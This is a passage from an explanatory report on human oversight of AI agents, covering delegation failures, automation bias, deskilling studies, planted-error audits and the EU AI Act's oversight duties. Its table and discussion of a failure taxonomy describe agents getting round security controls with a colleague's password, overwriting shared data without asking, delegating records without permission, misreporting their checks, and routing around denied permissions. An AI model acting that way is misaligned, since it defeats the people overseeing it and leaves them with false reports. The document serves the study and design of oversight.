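A list also can't include a choice that the agent didn't recognise as one, though an occasional independent audit can reveal missing choices. Earlier evidence that people seldom pick the right answer from a set of alternatives is another reason not to expect too much from the list. If the analyst changes nothing on it in months of use, either the agent's choices suit her unusually well or she has stopped reading it. She also needs to see the list before the report goes out.

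### Asking first and arguing both sides

Two proposals for how an agent could handle judgement calls are to ask for the user's position before giving its own, and to make the best case for both options. Neither seems to have been properly tested on judgement calls.

The closest evidence on asking people for their view first comes from the farm-programme trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, where the agent's lean had a smaller effect on participants who had already taken a side (53 points, compared with 72 overall). That may overstate the benefit of asking, because people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than people who are asked for one. Experiments where the questions have right answers, such as the meal experiment, show that making people think first can help them resist a wrong answer, but not whether it helps them form their own judgement.

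Having an agent argue both sides is easier to justify, because the agent in the trial rarely explained why a competent analyst might disagree with it. But an agent can still favour one side by writing a better case for it. It can also mislead by presenting the options as evenly matched when the data clearly favour one.

Researchers could test both ideas by repeating the trial with three agents. One would argue for its randomly assigned lean as before, one would ask for the analyst's view first, and one would present both cases before revealing its lean. If either change preserves people's own judgement, the effect of the lean should be smaller with that agent. Judging by the precision of the original trial, about 75 analysts per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the effect from 72 points to 53.

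### Failures that people are unlikely to notice

Designers also have to decide which kinds of misbehaviour the software should bring to people's attention. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, drew on 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents to build a taxonomy of delegation failures, meaning cases where an agent handles a task in a way its user didn't expect. The 23 categories fall into seven groups:

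- misreporting actions, sources or the state of the work
- overstepping, or needlessly asking for, permission
- flattery, overconfidence and similar social failings
- meeting a target while defeating its purpose
- departing from instructions or plans
- wasting resources or stopping too early
- exposing private information

The researchers then showed 73 experienced users written scenarios of these failures. Each person rated five categories for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. The failures that people judged more serious tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (*ρ* = −0.61). Four categories stood out as both serious and hard to notice:

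| Failure | Example in the analyst's work | What would reveal or prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting round a security control | Refused access to a database, the agent uses a colleague's saved password | A block outside the agent's control, with an alert to the company |
| Taking a consequential step without asking | It saves its cleaned data over the shared file | A prompt that the agent can't skip |
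| Delegating without permission | It gives customer records to a second agent | A record of every agent involved and what each can access |
| Misreporting what it did | It reports checking every date but checked one month | The software's own log, shown beside the agent's statement |

In all four cases, the agent doesn't ask or doesn't report accurately, so a designer can't rely on it to alert the person. A refusal may not stop the agent either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents are built to look for another way to do a task when a user denies permission, so a refusal should rule out the outcome as well as the particular command.

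Flattery and needless questions, by contrast, are visible in the conversation, so they don't need an alert. Exposure of private information probably does. Participants rated it among the most serious failures, and although only one of the 14 people who assessed it reported experiencing it, some of the others may have experienced it without finding out.

The ratings measure what people expect to notice, which may differ from what they would notice in practice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and some may have judged a failure more serious because it was hidden. The taxonomy also has no category for defensible choices that the agent never mentions, such as a questionable definition of a cancellation, so the list of judgement calls has to cover them.

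### Who should set the trade-off

Interrupting people makes an assistant less useful, so someone has to decide when a prompt is worthwhile. Suppose half a minute of the analyst's time costs 50 cents, a wrong overwrite of the shared file costs $2,000, and she would stop 80% of wrong overwrites if prompted. A prompt is then worthwhile if more than one overwrite in 3,200 is wrong. If a mistake costs only $5 to undo, more than one in eight would have to be wrong. Each new prompt also takes attention from the others, which is easy to overlook.

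The companies that sell agents now largely decide when a person must approve an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that the main alternative to approving actions by hand is often an AI reviewer that users have little or no control over. Leaving the choice entirely to the analyst isn't much better, because her employer bears most of the loss from a mistake and she may switch off too many approval prompts.

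The employer should therefore require a minimum set of stops that neither the employee nor the agent can remove, such as one before anything leaves the company or overwrites shared data. The employee can add stops and drop those that protect only her own drafts. The seller should provide the controls and publish how many harmful actions its filter misses. Where a mistake would hurt outsiders, such as customers whose records leak, the employer may also be tempted to check too little. This is a case for setting the minimum by law.

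Some decisions shouldn't come back to the analyst. Whether a paused subscription counts as a cancellation is a matter of company policy, and someone with the authority can settle it once and write the definition into the agent's instructions. The analyst would then only have to check that the agent followed it.

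## Keeping people alert and able to judge the work

Even that check requires the analyst to be willing to open the query and able to see from it whether the agent counted paused customers. She could lose either the willingness or the ability. A planted error or a reminder from her manager may be enough to start her checking again if she can still read queries but has stopped opening them. If she can no longer follow a query, she could open every one and still approve the wrong figure.

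Her reports won't show which of these has happened, because they can be good as long as the agent's work is good. To test her ability, her employer has to take the agent away, give her raw data and a question, and compare the result with work she did before she had the agent. Colleagues who never used an agent should take the same test, since skills change for other reasons too. The test should also include finished reports with errors, because an analyst who has become slow at writing queries might still be good at spotting a wrong one.

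### Doctors without their AI

The best-known test of how people perform when AI is taken away comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI system that points out polyps. The centres used the system on some days and not others, so the study could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

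However, the patients changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from the waiting list. They did 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are much less common before 60. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by separating patients under 60 from older ones. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination, and they had no centre without AI for comparison.

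Doctors using AI in the later months found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate for doctors working alone. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked helpful in previous trials partly because doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without it. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI.

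Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost any skill. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognize an adenoma. The researchers make the same point when arguing that no unrelated trend in the doctors' skills could explain the result. They suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A removal test can't distinguish that from a loss of ability unless people try equally hard both times.

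Okumura and colleagues' study of AI-assisted colonoscopy suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the study's result a reassuring signal.

### Learning less with help

Beginners who use AI can also fail to gain a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could write the full, correct code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The chatbot group scored 4.15 points lower on average (*p* = 0.010), which the researchers report as a 17% gap, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to work out why an agent's code is wrong. Programmers without the chatbot had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

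Scores varied widely with how people used the chatbot:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it to find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 24% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |

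The two people with the highest scores let the chatbot write the code, as did the group that averaged 39%, but then asked it questions about the code. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

The experiment shows what people failed to learn in about half an hour, not that anyone lost a skill they already had. It also doesn't show that AI makes people slower or dumber, since the two groups took about the same time and the quiz covered a single library. Goedecke observes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that readers are nonetheless treating the experiment as proof of both.

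Participants in a removal test can keep using AI after being told not to. In the first two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin solved this by switching to another recruitment platform and recording participants' screens.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a removal test in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for AI got 3.42 items right per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the raw gap doesn't show that the AI held anyone back. But people's results with AI consistently overstated how well they did without it afterward, so the analyst's employer can't judge her ability from her reports.

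*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) finds across controlled experiments that AI often improves the work at hand, while people's later ability to work without it is unchanged or lower, depending on how they interact with it. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because experiments are too small to show that and usage logs don't record what people can do alone.

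A widely reported survey by Lee and colleagues is weaker evidence. *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that 319 people who do problem-solving jobs described more than 900 uses of AI at work. Those who trusted its accuracy more reported thinking less critically about its output. Despite the headline, the survey can't show that anyone lost a skill, because it asked people how much critical thinking they did, not how well they could do it. It therefore offers only self-reported evidence about people's willingness to think critically.

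### Letting people meet failures

The practices meant to prevent these losses come mostly from aviation, industrial control and airport security. Researchers have tried parts of them with AI assistants, for example by telling programmers partway through an experiment which defects they had missed. But nobody seems to have tested whether any of these practices keeps people checking an assistant's work over months of use.

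One practice is to let trainees experience the system's failures instead of only warning them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail, but only half of the students saw it miss two of the ten faults in training. When the aid first missed a fault in the later test, 80% of the students who had only been warned overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen failures.

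The training did not help with a different kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but paid no more attention to the system when the aid was silent. If the analyst's training shows her an agent dropping records, she may learn to look for dropped records and still accept a bad definition. Her training should include an example of each kind of error that matters in her work.

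*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) repeated the exercise with 88 students, all of whom eventually got a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Only 4.5% of those who had also received one at the start of the session followed it, compared with 20.4% of the others. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference, so the effect of the early error seems to last for a couple of hours, though nobody in these experiments was tested again a month later.

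Some students checked the readings and were still wrong. Of the 11 who followed the final diagnosis, five had looked at every reading needed to reject it, but four of those five apparently hadn't taken in what they saw. A log of their checks would not have revealed this. It helps to explain why a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Experiencing automation failures can make the bias less common, but probably won't eliminate it.

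### Giving the work back for a while

People may also stay more alert if they sometimes do the automated task themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people use a flight simulator for three 30-minute sessions while an automated routine monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes, people were unlikely to notice when the routine failed. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more of the routine's failures after it resumed. Detection improved both when everyone in a group took over and when only those who had been monitoring badly did, so an employer may not need to interrupt everyone.

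Ten minutes of manual work can revive someone's attention but can't maintain a skill like data analysis. The experiment also ended about 40 minutes after the manual work, so it doesn't show how often people need to do it.

For the analyst, this might mean doing every tenth report from the raw data before she sees the agent's. She would get practice, and comparing the two reports would expose choices she might never have thought to question. If she leaves paused customers out and the agent counts them, the figures won't match and she'll want to know why. Her employer would also learn something about how often the agent is wrong.

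Doing one report in ten by hand adds considerable time. If a report takes her two days by hand and half a day with the agent, ten reports would take 6.5 days instead of 5. She could avoid most of the extra time by doing by hand only the part where someone has to choose definitions and exclusions, which is also where she most needs the practice.

### Making people answerable

People who doubt a machine don't always check it. In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students did tasks modelled on flying, half of them with an aid that told them when to act. The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had only their instruments missed 0.18. Yet those with the aid underestimated its reliability, estimating that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%. They also followed an average of 3.9 of its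 six wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that their gauges were always right.

If people don't act on their doubts, holding them responsible for errors might help, but studies of this conflict. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat, with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried the same idea on pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. They found a difference only when they later compared pilots by whether they said they felt accountable, and those who did may just have been more careful people.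 Professionals may also feel responsible already, which would leave an experimenter little to add.

The closest test of accountability with an AI assistant is the puzzle experiment described earlier, where payment and feedback together doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected. But participants didn't have to justify their decisions to someone else, which is what accountability at work usually involves.

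Responsibility also doesn't help people who lack the means to act on it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) warn that users of agents risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Before the employer holds the analyst responsible for the cancellation figure, it should give her time to check the figure, access to the query and the authority to hold back the report.

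### Planting errors in live work

Airport X-ray screening includes fake images of forbidden items, partly so that screeners keep seeing some. The analyst's employer could do something similar by inserting a few errors into the agent's reports and telling her afterwards whether she caught them.

This would make errors less rare, and people need less convincing to report something they see more often. Take the earlier example of a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who has adjusted to an error rate of 2% and catches 56% of errors. Planting as many errors again raises the rate to about 4%, which lowers the best criterion by

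ln(49 ÷ 24) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.36

If she adjusts to the new rate, she will catch about 69% of errors, but her false-alarm rate will rise from about 3% to 7%. In 1,000 decisions with 20 real errors, she will catch about three more errors and wrongly reject about 35 more correct decisions. If her criterion was already right for her agent, the extra false alarms outweigh the extra catches. Planted errors make sense for someone who has become too trusting or who needs to see kinds of error that the agent seldom makes.

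Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that an employer could respond to a missed one with a break, a change of task or retraining. Doing this after every miss would be a mistake, because someone who catches 80% of errors and gets one planted error a week would still miss one about every five weeks. She would have only a 4% chance of missing both errors in a given pair of consecutive planted errors, compared with 49% for someone who catches 30%. Two misses in a row are therefore a much better reason to step in.

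Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to rate their staff. An analyst whose bonus depended on catching planted errors would have reason to learn what they look like and look for those. The employer should therefore keep the results out of performance reviews.

Researchers have so far planted errors in AI assistants' work mainly to measure how well people check it, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. They don't yet know whether regularly planting errors keeps these people alert.

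### How biologists caught an agent's mistakes

Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows what people need to know to judge an agent's work. They observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. They describe three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it by setting instructions and limits before it starts.

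The case for auditing an agent's steps comes from a task about whether fruit flies move faster when a light is on. The agent's averages fell within the range the team had decided to accept, so it would have passed on its output alone. When the team checked the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but a different fly could have given a wrong answer. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", because the laboratory's practice is to work out an average for each fly and then average the flies.

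Auditing can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

For monitoring, Ryo described a quicker check. One task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plots the positions of the two front legs and checks that one line rises as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can look fine when the labels are wrong. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame.

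The scientists steering the agent had to decide how much of the method to put in its instructions. If the instructions were brief, the agent filled the gaps with its own assumptions. Writing detailed instructions meant that the scientists did much of the thinking in advance, and the team's supervisor worried that they would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent. Someone who just wants the work done faces a similar choice, since spelling out every detail takes away much of the benefit of delegating.

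To catch these mistakes, the scientists had to know how to average data on flies, how flies walk and how two programming languages count. A person who had only ever approved an agent's analyses might know none of this. However, these few cases come from one laboratory, and its scientists were looking for faults because they were testing agents. These cases don't show how often scientists who only want a result would look as closely.

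Passi and Singh conclude that users can't do this alone. They want developers to let users click on part of an output to see the steps that produced it, and employers to decide in advance who may stop an agent, demand a rerun or contest a result.

### Which skills can lapse

Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's agents erode the skills people need to oversee them. A user has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal, and the agent produces more plans, messages and actions than she can follow. She begins to approve them by habit. Because she does less of the work herself, she loses the practice she needs to judge it, so she approves even more. Developers may then treat her approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will produce more such summaries, and users will have even less reason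 to look closely.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and some steps in their argument have stronger evidence than others. Experiments show that people approve too readily and that beginners learn less when they hand over the work. There is much less evidence that supervising an agent makes experienced people lose skills they already have, and the Polish result may reflect a change in patients. Mitchell and colleagues present the effect on training as a possibility and don't measure it.

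They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. They propose remedies including regular work without AI, rotating people between tasks, and not letting people approve output that they stand to benefit from. Rotation and planted errors have the advantage of not relying on people to notice their own decline.

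Another reply is that some skills can safely lapse. Shen and Tamkin point out that accounting software moved accountants from doing calculations to finding better bookkeeping and tax strategies. They expect remembering a programming language's exact syntax to matter less too. Mitchell and colleagues would also let software do the checks that need no judgement, so the dispute is mostly about which skills people still need.

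The company can easily get this wrong if it looks only at its overall catch rate. Suppose that half of the agent's errors are arithmetic slips and half are bad definitions, and that the analyst catches 60% of each. The company installs an automatic check that catches every slip. She stops practising, and her catch rate for bad definitions falls to 20%. The company still catches 60% of errors overall (½ × 100% + ½ × 20%), but it now misses 80% of bad definitions, up from 40%.

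People can safely let a skill lapse if another person or a program reliably catches the errors they used that skill to catch. The analyst can stop practising arithmetic if a separate program recalculates every total and somebody at the company can still repair that program. She needs to remember how to tell whether a definition of a cancellation is sensible, unless a colleague who knows how reviews the definitions. Before she stops practising either skill, the company should plant the kind of errors she used to catch and see whether the program or colleague catches them.

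## Judging a claim that oversight works

A company can plant errors in an AI assistant's work and report how many its staff caught. But a customer or regulator may be told only that "a human reviews every decision", which could be true whether the reviewers catch nearly every error or click "approve" every four seconds.

Suppose the meal-kit company needs warehouse staff, and a supplier offers an agent that reads applications and recommends whom to interview. The supplier says that people keep effective oversight of the agent, and the company has to decide how far to trust that claim.

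### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such a system must be one that people can oversee effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the law calls automation bias
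- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

These duties fall on the provider, the company that supplies the system. Article 26 adds duties for the organisation that uses it. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), those duties include giving oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. Annex I covers AI in products that already need outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices and machinery. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists exemptions from Annex III, such as one for narrow procedural tasks, but none applies to a system that profiles people. The hiring agent would almost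 certainly count as high-risk, and the agent that writes the cancellation report almost certainly wouldn't. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk group.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has them applying from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. If a supplier says today that its hiring agent meets Article 14, it is reporting its own assessment against a future duty.

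Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, no limit on false alarms and no test of either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers have to enable awareness of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, because a warning alone didn't protect most of the students in the spacecraft simulation.

Proposed compliance checks tend to cover powers and procedures. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) would confirm that an operator can take control at any time and that the system records its actions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks who is responsible for oversight and whether they are adequately trained. A supplier could answer all of this truthfully without finding out whether its reviewers catch mistakes. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) also argues that a log can meet the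 literal terms of a record-keeping duty and still fail to support oversight.

The supplier's sentence better fits an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains that the test under this rule is whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 requires effective oversight.

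A person may have to do more than click to count as taking part in a decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who rubber-stamped the rejection of every candidate the software had marked red, and classes those rejections as solely automated. The ICO's audit advice, *Human review*, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, which is similar to planting errors.

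### Whether oversight rules do harm

A rule that requires oversight could make matters worse if the oversight doesn't work. Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasise the discretion of the official who decides, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

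Green first objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and their overrides often make decisions worse. For example, judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates.

The second objection is that the rules legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief, who had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time, all blamed the investigators.

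Green also discusses a Wisconsin ruling that let judges use a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. But the score is useful only if it sometimes changes sentences, which is what worried the court.

The first objection draws on many studies, although Green cites one in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The second rests on cases like these, which don't show how much more widely agencies use flawed systems because of oversight rules. That quantity decides whether the rules backfire. If a rule increases use of a system by a fraction *g*, and reviewers catch a share *h* of its errors, the number of uncaught errors changes by a factor of

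(1 + *g*) × (1 − *h*)

The rule increases uncaught errors if *g* is greater than *h* ÷ (1 − *h*). With reviewers who catch 30% of errors, this happens once use grows by more than 43%. With reviewers who catch 80%, use would have to grow more than fivefold. (This leaves out the correct decisions that reviewers spoil, which would make the rule look worse.)

There are still good reasons to keep oversight rules. If nobody has the power to override a system, even an obvious error stands, and a rejected applicant has nobody to appeal to. *Better together* connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias, and a catch rate measures neither accountability nor empathy. A rule that requires "effective" oversight also sets a standard that a company can fail, provided regulators ask for evidence.

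Green would require agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works, then get public approval before using the system. Green does not propose leaving decisions to algorithms. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, similarly wanted to rely on human overseers only where they had proved effective for the specific use. Both positions are compatible with a legal power to override, but not with treating that power as a safeguard before anyone has tested it, as the supplier's sentence encourages readers to do.

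### A test with 1,411 professionals

In an experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people correct for a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

First, 528 people in Germany and Italy played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict how an applicant would do. The "generic" models took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both.

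The researchers had 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned money according to how many sums their chosen applicants had solved, and bankers according to how much theirs had repaid. Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw advice from a fair model and 477 saw advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

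The warning had no detectable effect on how much people followed the advice. Even when either AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by applicants the bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Points repaid by applicants the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
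| Sums solved by applicants the recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by applicants the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, choices shifted against women and Italians. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter paper by the same team on the experiment, concludes that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences.

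These professionals rejected nearly half of the AI's strongest recommendations, but they ended up choosing applicants about as well as they had without AI, which was no better than picking at random. The number of overrides would therefore have made their oversight look better than it was. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases as well.

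The experiment is a weaker test of whether people are willing to prevent discrimination, because the researchers paid them for picking applicants who performed well, and following the generic AI's recommendations earned the most. The AI's advantage may also be overstated, because the researchers didn't test the models on applicants outside the training data. Still, the experiment shows that giving a person the final say doesn't guarantee fair outcomes. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend testing both the AI and the decisions people make with it for bias. For the meal-kit company, that means looking at who gets an interview after the human review.

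Professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations, so asking them whether they relied on it would have revealed little about whether they followed it.

### What each kind of evidence can support

A supplier asked for proof that oversight works may offer any of the measures covered so far. Each can support some claim, but often a narrower one than the supplier wants to make.

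| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports | Claim it is often wrongly used for |
|---|---|---|
| Approval logs | Someone approved the action before it happened; nobody opened a particular record | Someone judged whether the action was right |
| Confidence ratings | Reviewers feel sure of the result | The result is right |
| Time spent | Reviewers had, or didn't have, enough time to read the work | They looked for the errors that mattered |
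| Recall of decisions | Reviewers know which choices the work contains | They made those choices themselves |
| Planted errors | Reviewers caught a given share of these kinds of error under these conditions | They catch the same share of all real errors |
| Randomised leans | The assistant's preference shifted a group's judgement calls by a given amount | The resulting choices were wrong, or a particular person was swayed |
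| Repeated tests over months | These people's catch rate held up, or fell, during that period | It will stay the same with a new version or new staff |
| Removal tests | People can, or can't, do the work without the assistant | They check its work when they have it |

Planting errors, either once or repeatedly, is the only way to measure what share of errors people catch. A company that delegates many judgement calls also needs a test that randomly varies which option the assistant leans towards.

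### An audit in which reviewers catch 18 errors out of 20

Suppose the supplier did test its reviewers. It gave them 200 of the agent's recommendations and planted an error in 20 of them, such as rejecting an applicant for lacking a forklift licence that is listed in the application. The reviewers caught 18 of the errors, and the supplier advertises a catch rate of 90%.

With only 20 errors, the true rate could be quite different. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the top end. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of errors and *z* is 1.96, it runs between

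[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors, so the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 70% to 97%. If the agent makes 500 such errors a year, the reviewers could miss between about 14 and 150 of them. They would have to catch 35 out of 35 to raise the lower end of the interval above 90%. So far, the company can conclude that these reviewers probably catch at least 70% of errors like the planted ones, as long as the misses didn't all come from one careless reviewer.

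**How many correct recommendations did they reject?** If they rejected 9 of the 180 correct ones (5%), *d′* is about 2.9, and they are very good at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. If they rejected 108 (60%), *d′* is about 1.0, and they caught most of the errors by rejecting most of what they saw. At work, where they have to finish reviewing everything, they would probably have to reject fewer recommendations and would miss more errors.

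**Were the errors silent?** If all 20 errors were silent, the 90% stands. But if 12 of them triggered an on-screen warning and the reviewers caught all 12, they caught only 6 of the 8 silent errors, or 75%, with an interval from 41% to 93%. The company can then no longer rule out that reviewers miss most silent errors.

**Did the reviewers know about the test?** If they knew only that some work during the year might contain planted errors, the result is a fair guide to how well they catch errors on an ordinary day. If the supplier announced the test that morning, the result shows how well they catch errors when they are looking for them. The programming experiment suggests that this can be well above their ordinary performance, so the company should ask for an unannounced repeat. If the reviewers then catch 9 of 20 silent errors (45%, with an interval from 26% to 66%), the company should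 use that figure, even though the tests are too small to prove that the announcement made the difference.

If the people tested had used the agent daily for a year, the result already reflects whatever habits they have formed. If they had started two weeks before, the result shows only how carefully newcomers check, and the company should ask for another test in six months. That test should be larger, because even a fall from 18 out of 20 to 12 out of 20 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.065).

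The supplier can say that experienced reviewers caught most silent errors of the kinds tested, and rejected few correct recommendations, on what they thought was an ordinary day, if the answer to every question is the best one. If the answers are the worst ones, the same result of 18 out of 20 shows little more than that new reviewers notice warnings and object a lot when they know someone is testing them.

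### Questions for an assessor, in order

An assessor can stop at the first question that the company can't answer, because the later answers depend on it.

1. Which decisions does "every decision" cover? A reviewer may see each recommendation but never the rule that decided which applications the agent read in full.
2. What can the reviewer do about a bad decision, and is there time to do it? Someone with 400 applications to approve by noon can't override much.
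3. Who decides what counts as an error? For judgement calls, ask instead how far the agent's lean changes what reviewers choose.
4. How many errors did reviewers catch, out of how many, and how many correct decisions did they reject? A percentage without the counts isn't enough.
5. Were the errors silent, and did they resemble the ones the agent really makes?
6. What did the reviewers know about the test?
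7. How long had they used the agent, and has anyone repeated the test since, including after each new version?
8. What happens to the people affected? *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* warns against judging by the number of complaints, because people may not know how to object or may fear the consequences. The company should recheck a random sample of approved decisions, including rejections that nobody disputed.
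9. What will the company do if the catch rate falls, and who has the authority to switch the agent off?
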